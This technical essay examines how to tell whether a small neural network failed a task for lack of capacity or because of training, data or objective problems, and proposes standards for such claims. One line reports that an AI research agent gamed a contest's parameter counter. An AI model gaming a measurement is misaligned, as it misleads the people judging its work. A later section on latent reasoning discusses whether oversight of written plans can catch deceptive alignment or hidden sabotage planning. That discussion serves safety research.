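Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) demonstrate optimization failure unusually directly in *The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*. They pruned ResNet-50 gradually during training, removing between 80% and 98% of its weights. They then trained a sparse network with the final mask from the start, using either the dense network's starting weights or new ones. Both attempts ended with a much higher training loss than the pruned network. All three networks have the same connections, so the sparse architecture can reach a lower training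 loss than training it from the start achieved.

The researchers then moved the sparse network's weights in a straight line from their starting values to the pruned weights, and the training loss fell along the whole path. The loss curve looked almost the same whether the path began at the dense network's starting weights or at new random ones, so the original starting weights had no visible advantage here. Gradient descent can miss such a path because the locally steepest direction may not lead to the lowest point.

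Once training had settled in a poor solution, a path to a better one was harder to find. On a straight line from there to the pruned weights, the loss rose as high as it is for random weights. Evci and colleagues also searched for curved paths, but found none along which the loss kept falling while the missing connections stayed at zero. When they let those connections return, they consistently found paths with a much lower loss. This suggests that a dense network's extra weights help it escape poor solutions that trap a sparse one. The sparse network may still have an escape path that the search missed, since the search was itself an optimization that could fail.

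### Reusing the mask

A mask often fails with starting weights other than the ones it was found with, which suggests that it is not simply a good small architecture. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose a reason in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. Two networks with different starting weights may therefore learn similar solutions with the neurons in a different order. A mask from one network then keeps the wrong connections in the other.

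To test this, the researchers trained two dense networks and matched up neurons that responded similarly to the same images. They reordered the first network's mask accordingly and applied it to the second network's weights from early in training. These are the results with 90% of the weights removed:

| Sparse network | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Four times wider, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask with its own early weights | 91.15% | 75.35% |
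| Reordered mask, other network's weights | 89.38% | 72.48% |
| Original mask, other network's weights | 88.68% | 71.05% |

Reordering closed 28% of the gap in the first case and 33% in the second. Adnan and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to imperfect matching, since finding the best match is computationally hard and their algorithm only approximates it. The matching was more accurate in wider networks, where the reordered mask also came closer to the ticket.

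The method still needs a second dense network trained to completion, so someone who can train only the small network cannot obtain the mask. Neither the ticket nor the reordered mask worked well from completely untrained weights.

### The same number of weights in a different network

LeNet's ticket works with about 9,600 weights. A dense network with the same number of layers and about as many weights has roughly 12 neurons in its first hidden layer and four in its second:

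784 × 12 + 12 × 4 + 4 × 10 = 9,496

Each of those 12 neurons is connected to all 784 pixels of the image. In the ticket, up to 300 neurons are connected to about 28 pixels each. The small dense network cannot reproduce that arrangement, so the ticket's success doesn't prove that the dense network has enough capacity. It does prove that the full LeNet has enough, since the full LeNet can set its other weights to zero, but that was already clear because the full LeNet had learned the task.

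The mask also holds information. Specifying which 3.6% of 266,000 connections to keep takes up to about 60,000 bits, or roughly six bits for each surviving weight. That is more than the two to four bits per parameter that language models stored in the memorization experiments. Much of this information may be irrelevant to the task. But the mask came from training the dense network on the data, so counting only the surviving weights leaves out part of what the ticket has learned.

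Structured pruning gives more useful evidence about dense networks because it removes whole channels, the convolutional equivalent of neurons, and leaves a smaller dense network. For the structured methods they tested, Liu and colleagues found that these smaller networks usually did at least as well when trained from new random weights as when trained from the weights they inherited. One reduced version of VGG-16 finished 2.75 percentage points below the full network on ImageNet when both trained for the same number of epochs, but 0.21 points above it with longer training. With only the shorter training run, the reduced network would have looked too small.

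Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that dense networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that might be winning tickets, much as extra width gives training more random draws. They say they have not tested this. The conjecture is about how likely training is to succeed, so even if it is true, we cannot use it to find the smallest network that could do the task.

### Ten parameters for ten-digit addition

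A network with hand-set weights, such as the two-neuron solution for athletes' names, needs no training. AdderBoard, a public contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, compares hand-set and trained networks on one task. Entrants try to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random problems. The model must use attention and write the answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the adding.

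The contest began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest model they could. One produced a model with 6,080 parameters and the other produced one with 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained model on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. Outside the leaderboard, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a trained model with 57 parameters, and *TinyAdder* is a hand-coded model with nine. In October, *Infinity Machine* (2026) reported that an AI research agent had designed a five-parameter model in eight minutes for $1.05. The model got all 10,010 of the contest's test problems right.

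The early trained entries show how far a size threshold can move. The entrant with the 6,080-parameter model reported an abrupt improvement at a width of 16, and several entrants saw accuracy fall sharply below about 800 parameters. The 62-parameter model has a width of three. Entrants reached that size by changing the architecture as well as the training, so the drop near 800 parameters may have reflected a real limit of the earlier designs, but it was not a limit on transformers in general.

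*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how a hand-coded entry with 36 parameters works. Its attention gives each digit ten times the weight of the digit to its right, so the attention output holds the total of the two numbers as a single value. The model then subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest digit that fits into what is left. For 27 + 15 = 42, the tens digit is 4 because 40 fits and 50 does not, which leaves 2 for the units.

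This method needs more precision than the 32-bit format provides, because the total of two ten-digit numbers can be almost 20 billion, which takes 35 bits to store exactly. The model therefore runs in 64-bit arithmetic. Its designer doubts that a transformer could feasibly learn this solution, partly because hardly anyone trains in 64-bit and partly because the model's very large output scores would make training unstable. The weights don't show whether the same architecture could do the task in 32-bit arithmetic. However, only two of the 21 hand-coded entries on the board list 64-bit arithmetic, and the ten-parameter leader is not one of them.

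### What the contest counts

Papailiopoulos counts each distinct parameter once, however many times the network uses it, and does not count fixed positional encodings. Under these rules, a designer can put much of the solution into the architecture without raising the parameter count. The 36-parameter model has 95 nonzero numbers when written out as ordinary matrices. *TinyAdder* acknowledges pushing the rules by aggressively reusing the same numbers. In the session after the five-parameter result, the agent in *Infinity Machine* gamed the parameter counter.

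Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest that also counts shared weights only once but includes frozen parameters and most stored constants. MicroAdder's count of 57 leaves out ten frozen numbers for positions. The rival contest would count them if the code stored them as parameters or constants.

When a small transformer fails at addition, the shape of a successful model matters more than its parameter count. The ten-parameter entry has one layer, one attention head, a width of two and two feed-forward neurons. An ordinary network of that shape has many more than ten weights because none of them have to be equal. They can still take equal values, so the hand-coded solution is one of the network's possible settings. The proof also applies to the ordinary network as long as the other details match, including the positional encoding, the activation function and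 the input format.

### From one seed in ten to three in three

A hand-coded model shows that weights exist, and MicroAdder shows how much the training recipe affects whether a run finds them. Zarechnev and Claude trained a one-layer model with a width of five, starting from random weights. (Some other entries in the trained category began as larger trained models that their designers compressed.)

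Carrying is the difficult part. A column passes along a carry from the column to its right, without creating one itself, only when its two digits add up to nine, which happens in one random column out of ten. The chance that five columns in a row all do this is 1 in 100,000, so random training examples contain very few long carries.

In an early recipe, 30% of the examples were heavy in carries, and the program removed them once the model got more than 90% of digits right. Accuracy then fell, the program restored the examples, and the cycle repeated. With this recipe, about one seed in ten learned to add at 75 parameters. The new recipe started with 80% carry-heavy examples and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With it, all three seeds learned to add at 74 parameters.

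If the true success rate were still one in ten, the chance of three successes in a row would be only 1 in 1,000, so the new recipe almost certainly helped. It changed both the share of carry-heavy examples and how they faded, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. Zarechnev and Claude describe the new success rate as 100%, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 37% at 95% confidence. They list one working seed for the 57-parameter model.

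Some simplifications failed on a larger version of the model but later worked on a smaller one. When all the normalization steps shared one set of weights, a model of width six reached only 61.5%, while the model of width five learned the task. The wider model also had two small attention heads instead of one larger one, so it may not have been able to reproduce the narrower model exactly. Even so, its failure did not show that addition needs separate normalization weights.

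Zarechnev and Claude make a similar inference about the feed-forward layer. They conclude that detecting carries "genuinely requires two hidden dimensions", but their only evidence is a failed training run, in which a version with one feed-forward neuron got 60% of digits right.

They also measure what they call a discoverability gap, the number of parameters a trained model needs beyond a hand-coded one. They took 36 to 40 parameters as the hand-coded minimum, which makes their 57-parameter model about 1.4 times the minimum. The ratio is 5.7 against the board's ten-parameter model. Neither figure isolates the extra parameters that training requires, because the models differ in more than how they got their weights. For example, the 36-parameter model has two layers, reads digits in the usual order and needs 64-bit arithmetic, while MicroAdder has one layer and reads the units digit first.

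Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, found a larger gap with short convolutions in place of attention. In theory, about ten parameters should be enough for 99.5% accuracy, but the model that learned the task had 181. Liu gives two reasons for needing the extra size. Weights in the ratio 1:10:100 are hard to learn through training, and some ReLU neurons can become permanently inactive.

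### Copying a larger network and compiling a program

In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output scores of a larger one (the teacher). These scores contain more information than the correct labels alone. If the student reaches the target after the same architecture failed on ordinary labels, its weights prove that this exact architecture can represent a solution.

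Ba and Caruana (2014) reported successes of this kind in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* They trained shallow networks to imitate deep ones on speech and image recognition, and the shallow networks reached accuracies that researchers had previously obtained only with deep networks, in some cases with the same number of parameters. Urban and colleagues (2016) had less success in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* On CIFAR-10 images, the student networks could be shallower than their teacher, but only those with several convolutional layers came close to its accuracy.

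Ba and Caruana's successful students prove that their shallow architectures could reach the reported accuracies. Urban and colleagues' unsuccessful students do not prove that shallow networks lack the capacity for CIFAR-10, because training by imitation can also fail. Those failures are still better evidence of a capacity limit than ordinary failed runs, since the same method worked on students with more convolutional layers.

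A compiler can set a network's weights automatically, without training. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. ALTA (Shaw et al., 2024) also allows loops, and includes programs for parity and addition that work on inputs of any length. Compiled networks are often much wider than necessary, because the compiler gives the program's variables separate dimensions. If a compiled network of width 200 solves a task, that doesn't show whether a trained network of width 64 failed because it was too small.

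Loops raise a similar problem with depth. ALTA can compile programs into Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. A program with a loop may need more than four passes through that layer, so the compiled weights would not show whether a four-layer transformer is deep enough.

### How closely a proof matches the failed network

These kinds of evidence run from the closest match to the loosest:

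| Working weights come from | What they prove about the failed network |
|---|---|
| The same architecture after different training, including distillation or gradual pruning to the same mask | It has enough capacity |
| Hand-set or compiled weights in the same architecture | It has enough capacity, at the numerical precision that the weights need |
| A narrower, sparser or weight-sharing network that fits inside it | It has enough capacity, if it can reproduce the smaller network exactly |
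| A network with a different positional encoding, activation function or input format | Nothing certain, though success makes a capacity limit less plausible |
| A winning ticket with the same number of weights but more neurons | Nothing certain, because the failed network may be unable to copy the ticket's wiring |

Bai and colleagues' multiplication model and Evci and colleagues' pruned networks belong in the top row. Most AdderBoard entries belong in the fourth row if the failed network is a standard transformer, because they use unusual positional encodings or share weights in unusual places. An entry belongs in the third row instead if the failed network has the same components and is at least as wide.

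Even a small component can affect whether one network fits inside another. Many transformers use a normalization step that divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. If a researcher copies a width-five model into a width-six model and fills the sixth entry with zero, the mean is taken over six entries instead of five, so the normalized values are about 10% too large. The step's adjustable scale can cancel this difference. If that scale is fixed at 1 in the wider model, the researcher has to correct for the difference in the next layer's weights instead.

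## How a toy model's failure enters a safety argument

A small model's failure matters to AI safety only if it carries over to larger models. The argument usually has four steps:

1. A small model, trained in a particular way, did not learn to do X.
2. No model of that size and design can do X.
3. Larger models of the same kind cannot do X either.
4. Because they cannot do X, they are less dangerous or easier to oversee.

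The cause of the original failure determines where this argument breaks:

| Cause of the failure | Does it carry over to larger models? | What could make the ability appear |
|---|---|---|
| Proved limit on depth | Yes, if they have the same number of layers and meet the theorem's assumptions | More layers, or written intermediate steps |
| Too little width | No | A wider model |
| Optimization failure | Only while developers keep the same training recipe | A new recipe, even at the same size |
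| Objective mismatch or data failure | Only while the loss and data stay similar | A different loss or different data |

Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved a depth limit on computing parity, but only for one-layer transformers, so the theorem does not carry over to language models, which have many more layers.

If training caused the failure, step 2 is false. This was the case for a small transformer that learned multiplication once Bai and colleagues changed its training. Step 3 can still come true for a while, because developers may train larger models in the same way and get the same failure. But step 3 is then a forecast about how people will train models. Saparov and colleagues' prediction that scale will not produce robust graph search is also a forecast of this kind.

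### Two facts in separate documents

The best-documented example is two-hop reasoning, which means combining two facts to answer one question. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first identify John Lennon, the bridge between the two facts, and then recall Yoko Ono. Language models do this easily when they can write out the intermediate step. Doing it without writing anything is called latent reasoning.

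Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, tested latent reasoning on fictional facts, so that no model could have memorized the answers. They invented 693 sets of facts, each linking a person to a spouse and the spouse to a city of birth. For 450 sets, they fine-tuned models on both single facts and on the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, they trained models only on the single facts and tested them on the two-hop question. With 30 paraphrases of each question, this came to 68,580 question-answer pairs.

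Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could reason in writing, but scored at chance when they couldn't. Llama and Qwen assigned the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other answers.

Balesni and colleagues then tried to repair the failure in Llama. A transformer processes its layers in order, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, so accuracy should be near 50% if order were the only problem. The researchers trained the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy did not recover. Adding a loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge person internally did not help either.

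The models had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Balesni and colleagues still raised the possibility that general latent reasoning is "a fundamental limitation of LLMs", and they tentatively drew two implications for safety. If models cannot reason internally, agents built from them may have to plan in writing, where people can more easily oversee them. Deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that its developers would not want, might also require latent reasoning, so it might be less likely to lead to a loss of control if models lack that ability.

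The set-up was as artificial as a toy task, although these were not toy models. The evidence was again a set of failed training runs.

### The 2025 revision

In 2025 Balesni and colleagues revised the paper and retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. Models still failed to combine two fictional facts, but they could combine a fictional fact with a real one learned in pretraining. The revised paper therefore concludes that language models can do latent two-hop reasoning. It warns that artificial experiments can produce spurious failures and that memorization can produce spurious successes.

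The revision kept the original measurement but dropped the suggestion of a fundamental limitation. The paper also proposed giving agents whole tasks and having another model monitor what they write, as a more direct way to judge whether written reasoning is enough for oversight.

### Fifty times as much training

Experiments on small transformers had already suggested an explanation for the original failure. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on 40,000 random facts about 2,000 entities. They used 95% of these facts to build two-hop training questions, about 7.2 questions per fact. The other 5% appeared in training only as single facts.

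The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, and until then its accuracy on new two-hop combinations of the 95% never exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 50 times as much training. Anyone who had stopped at ten times as much would probably have reported that the ability was weak or missing. With 18 two-hop questions per fact, the model reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting the training data.

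On questions built from the reserved 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million steps. Larger models did not change this. Wang and colleagues examined the network's layers and found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers retrieve the second. The upper layers therefore need their own copy of any fact that serves as a second hop, but training does not lead them to store a fact that never appears in that role.

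Balesni and colleagues tested this kind of fact. Neither fact in a test question had been part of a two-hop question in training. In the 450 complete sets, their data also had only one two-hop question for every two single facts, about a fourteenth of Wang and colleagues' main ratio. They acknowledged that this might have put too little pressure on the model to learn two-hop reasoning. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that models would fail on these facts even if models have no general limit on latent reasoning.

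The same small transformers also learned to compare two entities, for example by age, and this ability did extend to facts they had never seen in a comparison. A comparison needs both facts at once rather than in sequence, so the lower layers can retrieve both. Since the models could do this kind of latent reasoning, "latent reasoning" is too broad a label for what they failed to do.

### A hundred times as much data

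Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, kept the network fixed and varied the amount of data. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on facts about 500 people with 20 kinds of relation, then asked questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" With 20,000 two-hop questions in training, the model got 99.9% of new ones right. Longer chains needed far more:

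| Training questions | Accuracy, three hops | Accuracy, four hops |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 400,000 | 100% | 4.0% |
| 1,000,000 | not run | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | not run | 100% |

The model did almost as badly after training on a million four-hop questions as it had after 20,000, but it scored perfectly after two million. The failures in the table are therefore not capacity limits. Two million is only an eighth of all possible four-hop questions, whereas the 20,000 two-hop questions were half of all possible two-hop questions. With each added hop, the model needs many more examples but a smaller share of the possible questions.

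How much data a model needs depends partly on how it is trained. When Yao and colleagues started training with two-hop questions, then added three-hop and finally four-hop ones, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough for a perfect score.

They also prove a lower bound on depth, which looks like the kind of limit that could carry over to larger models. For some sets of relations, a transformer that follows k hops needs at least

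layers ≥ k / (8 × precision in bits × width × heads)

The proof assumes that the model attends to the same places whichever person the question names. With 16-bit precision, a width of 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem rules out a one-layer network of that size only for chains of more than 1.2 million hops. Adding width or heads raises this limit, so the bound gives no reason to think a large model can't do two-hop or four-hop reasoning.

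### The same four layers, used twice

If the upper layers lack a copy of some facts, they could share the lower layers' weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using data built like Wang and colleagues'. Their ordinary eight-layer transformer could use a fact as the first hop even if it had seen that fact only on its own, never in a two-hop question, but it failed whenever this was true of the second fact. They then trained a version whose top four layers had the same weights as its bottom four, so information passed through the same four layers twice. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the second fact was new to two-hop questions, and to 84% when both were.

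This comes close to settling the question of capacity. An ordinary eight-layer transformer can hold two copies of the same four layers, so the shared weights are also a possible setting of the network that failed, as long as the two versions match in other respects. The ordinary network was big enough. It had fitted all its training data with a method that did not extend to the reserved facts, which makes this a data failure. (The repair was less complete elsewhere. In a Llama-style network the two figures were 83% and 54%, and on real facts from Wikidata the original design scored 79% and 66%.)

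Sharing weights does not let a model combine every fact it learns. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to weight-sharing transformers that had already mastered two-hop questions. The models could often use a new fact immediately as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they found the bridge entity but could not answer the question. This is probably the closest toy version of the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, who also added fictional facts to models that had finished pretraining. The difficulty with new second hops would explain why a fictional fact followed by a real one is easier to combine than two fictional facts.

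More varied data sped up learning here too. He and colleagues' models needed about a million steps to master the reserved facts, but 300,000 were enough when training included questions that used each reserved fact in both positions. Both sets of models handled new facts equally well.

### Large models in 2026

A 2026 paper in Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* series reports that latent two-hop reasoning is still rare in models with billions of parameters. It tested 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one or two trillion tokens. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each described as born in the same year as a named person from the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Nearly every model scored within five percentage points of the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three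 years, although all of them were at least 99% accurate when the prompt stated the year directly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed in 500 tokens of unrelated text.

Allen-Zhu considers memory size an unlikely cause because the whole question takes about 100 tokens, which fit easily in every model's memory. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends putting simple two-hop examples into pretraining early. The paper sums up the general point as "existence is cheap; learnability is everything". It also defends small experiments on the grounds that synthetic tests on models of under 100 million parameters had predicted several differences between architectures that showed up at 8 billion. Predicting which design learns a skill more easily, as those tests did,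 is a safer use of toy models than predicting what no large model will ever do.

By January 2026, the strongest commercial models could do latent two-hop reasoning fairly well. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions that chain unrelated real facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

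| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, these scores come from prompts with filler, a count from 1 to 300, added after the question. The filler contains no information, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four hops. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its written reasoning, so Greenblatt suppressed it indirectly and estimates a slightly under 10% chance that this seriously inflated the scores.

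The results do not show which change caused the improvement. Newer models differ from GPT-4 in data and training as well as size, and Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. A new training method can also help. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, a 2026 paper, reports that its method achieves two-hop accuracy similar to that of written reasoning.

The scores are enough to reject a general claim that models cannot do this, and they also count against an older prediction. In January 2023, Leo Gao predicted that language models would continue to struggle to combine facts without written reasoning. One test question asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered it correctly all 128 times, and Greenblatt judges the prediction wrong.

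### Which mistake costs more?

If people wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something, they may rely on a safeguard that may not work. If a developer had taken the 2024 result as proof that agents must plan in writing, and had relied on reading their plans, each improvement in latent reasoning would have weakened that safeguard with no visible sign in the plans. Greenblatt considers the scores with filler the most relevant to the risk from misaligned models, because a model at work will usually have some spare text over which it can reason unseen.

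The balance can be put as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a claim of inability is wrong, H the harm from trusting it when it is wrong, and W the cost of unnecessary precautions when it is right. Trusting the claim has the lower expected cost only if

p < W / (H + W)

If misplaced trust would do 20 times as much harm as needless caution, trust is justified only when p, the probability that it is misplaced, is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Failed fine-tuning runs on four models can hardly justify that much confidence about models nobody has trained yet.

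Even when a model truly cannot do a task, that inability may offer less protection than it seems to. A reader of Greenblatt's post asked what danger these tests were meant to detect, since a model would probably have seen the facts relevant to sabotage together in training. Greenblatt replied that the tests may indicate a broader weakness in what models can work out without writing. But the information a misaligned model would need for sabotage or escape would be much more closely associated than the unrelated facts in the test. A model could fail every question about Tesla's age and atomic numbers and still combine the facts it needs for a hidden plan.

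A false conclusion that a model can do a task usually comes from a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training text, or because the United States is a good guess. To prevent this, Yang and colleagues excluded questions whose opening name and answer might have appeared together in training.

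Someone who mistook the shortcut for reasoning might spend effort guarding against hidden planning that the model cannot do. They might also give up on written reasoning as a means of oversight while it still worked. Similarly, interpretability researchers who tested a method on the compressed-computation model could have rejected it for failing to find computation in superposition that was probably never there.

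If a model passed a test only by using a shortcut, researchers can find this out at any time by removing the shortcut and running the test again. But a mistaken conclusion that models cannot do a task lasts until some model succeeds. If researchers have stopped testing for the ability, the first success may occur in a model that people are already using.

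## Proposed standards for attributing a failure

A paper on a toy model can report that the model did not learn a task and then conclude, without further evidence, that it cannot. Sorting claims into four grades, each with its own requirements, would make that step visible. The grades and the order of tests below are a new proposal, not an established convention, but they build on norms that researchers developed for the related problem of deciding which of two models performs better.

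### Earlier norms for reporting a search

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed that which model performs better can depend on how much each one is tuned. They trained logistic regression and a convolutional network to classify the sentiment of short texts, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy in searches of fewer than 10 settings, but the convolutional network did in longer searches. They therefore recommend that papers report the expected result at each tuning budget as well as the best result.

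When a run either solves a task or doesn't, their estimate takes a simple form. If k of N trials succeeded, the chance that a search of n trials finds at least one success is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^n

With 3 successes in 50 trials, a search of 10 trials has an estimated 46% chance of finding at least one success. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of estimate is biased and tends to be too low. Drawing the 10 trials from the 50 without repeats removes the bias and gives 50%. The correction may not matter much in practice, since *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions. By either estimate, a search of 10 trials would miss the solution about half the time.

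If every trial fails, both versions give zero at every budget, and Dodge and colleagues make no claims about budgets larger than the one used. An upper bound on the probability of success is more useful here, but readers can calculate it only if the paper reports the number of trials. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, 10% reported the number of trials and 8% reported the range searched.

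Changing the seed captures only part of the random variation in a result. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated training 200 times for each source of randomness on five tasks. Resampling the training data caused the most variation, and new starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the hyperparameter search, with everything else fixed, mattered about as much as new starting weights. They recommend randomizing as many of these sources as possible. In their grid search experiments, they shifted the grid slightly between repetitions, which would also help with a model like Mamba, whose working learning rates can lie between the points of a fixed grid.

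### Four grades of claim

| Evidence | Not learned under this recipe | Not learned under a tuned search | Probably a capacity limit | Proved capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | At least 10 | At least 59 trials per width, each with a new seed | The same, plus a measured detection rate | None |
| Learning rate | One, reported | Tuned at each width | Tuned at each width | Irrelevant |
| Training budget | Fixed in advance | Several times the slowest success at larger widths | The same, with no sign of hidden progress | Irrelevant |
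| Loss and data | The original | The original | At least one variant of each | Irrelevant, if the target stays the same |
| Existence proof | Not needed | Not needed | At least two methods tried, which work at a larger size | A proof that none exists |

The thresholds are conventions that researchers can adjust, as long as they report the numbers.

A claim of the lowest grade describes what happened in a set of runs. For example: "None of ten seeds solved the task within 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, so this recipe's success probability is below 26% at 95% confidence." Such a claim requires no further experiments, and it stays true if someone later finds a recipe that works.

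For a tuned search, the simplest design draws a new learning rate, weight decay and seed at random for every trial, so that one calculation covers all three. If all of 59 trials fail, at most about 5% of the combinations in the search range succeed, at 95% confidence. Suppose a model trains only within a twofold band of learning rates, and the search covers a hundredfold range. The band is 15% of that range on a logarithmic scale, so if every seed works inside it, 20 random trials would miss it 4% of the time.

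Each width needs its own hyperparameter search of the same size. Dodge and colleagues point out that when a model with a larger tuning budget wins, the budget may be the reason, and the same is true when a wide network beats a narrow one. The search must also succeed at some larger width, because otherwise a bug in the data or the code could explain all the failures.

A tuned search that fails is not evidence of a probable capacity limit, however many trials it includes. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) give an example in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. They trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, with only three hidden units. It read strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, and had to predict each next symbol wherever the string so far determines it. They trained 3,360 configurations,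 varying the seed, starting weights, amount of data, regularization and stopping rule, but not the learning rate. The network with the best validation loss scored 77.3% on strings of up to 1,500 a's and made its first mistake at 73 a's.

Lan and colleagues also set the weights of the same architecture by hand, so that one unit counts up at each a and down at each b. That network is right at every length, which shows that three units can count reliably. Someone who saw only the search might have concluded that they cannot. The hand-set network's training loss was 0.358, the same as the best trained network's. Another trained network reached 0.357 but scored only 65%. The training loss therefore gave almost no reason to prefer the correct counter.

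The third grade requires attempts to find working weights by other means, such as distillation, pruning or hand construction. If those attempts fail, they are evidence of a capacity limit only if the same methods succeed at a slightly larger size. Changing the loss and the data guards against cases like this one, where the original training loss is nearly the same for a solution and a near miss.

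Proving a capacity limit requires showing that no setting of the weights can do the task. The claim should state the theorem's conditions, including precision, input format and the accuracy required. Adler and Shavit's bound, for instance, applies to a family of functions as a whole, not to any individual function in it.

Some proofs are easy because they establish only a weak bound. In associative recall with 64 pairs, if each value can be any of 8,192 tokens, the values alone carry 64 × 13 = 832 bits. A recurrent model whose state holds fewer bits than that cannot answer every possible query correctly, even if it knows the keys in advance.

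### Five tests, cheapest first

A single success shows that the model has enough capacity for the task, so tests that might produce one with little compute should come first. In this table, "solves" includes solving held-out examples.

| Test | Outcome | What the outcome rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Start from known weights | They solve the task in the architecture that failed | A capacity limit |
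| | Training keeps the solution, at a lower loss than the failed run's | Objective mismatch |
| | The loss falls and the solution disappears | Optimization failure, as the reason this solution was missing |
| | The loss rises | Nothing more, until a run at a lower learning rate |
| Add a hint, then remove it | The model solves the task without the hint | A capacity limit |
| | It needs the hint, or fails even with it | Nothing |
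| Tune at each width | Some setting works | A capacity limit |
| | None works, but the same search succeeds at a larger width | A high success rate anywhere near the center of the search |
| Extend training | A late success | A capacity limit |
| | Still no success | A delay shorter than the new budget |
| Search for a lower bound | A proof that no weights meet the target | Every explanation except a capacity limit |
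| | No proof | Nothing |

If no weights that solve the task are known, the researcher has to start with the hint. A serious search for a lower bound comes last, but counting the bits the task requires takes a few minutes and is worth doing before any training.

### Starting from a known solution

The transplant test loads weights that solve the task into the architecture that failed. Before any further training, the researcher calculates the full training objective for those weights, including any weight decay, and compares it with the failed run's. If the known solution has a lower objective, training failed to find a better solution. A higher value means that minimizing the objective favors the failed run's weights, so the failure is an objective mismatch, or a data failure if the failed run also does worse on held-out examples.

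The next step is to train from the known weights with the original recipe. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this with small recurrent networks on three formal languages. They call a network that solves its task perfectly a "golden" network. Starting from golden weights, they ran gradient descent with no penalty on the weights, with a penalty on their absolute size (L1), or with one on their squared size (L2). The table gives the gap between each network's test loss and the theoretical best:

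| Task | Golden weights | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 2.1% |
| Matched parentheses | 0.8% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 4.4% |

Every run ended with a worse test loss than it started with. Without a penalty, the training loss fell in all three tasks while the test loss rose, which is the pattern a data failure produces. The penalties usually pushed the networks further from the perfect solutions. Abudy and colleagues conclude that these solutions are not even local minima of the penalized objectives. They used one seed and one learning rate, so the changes of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points are weak evidence, but the larger changes fit their conclusion.

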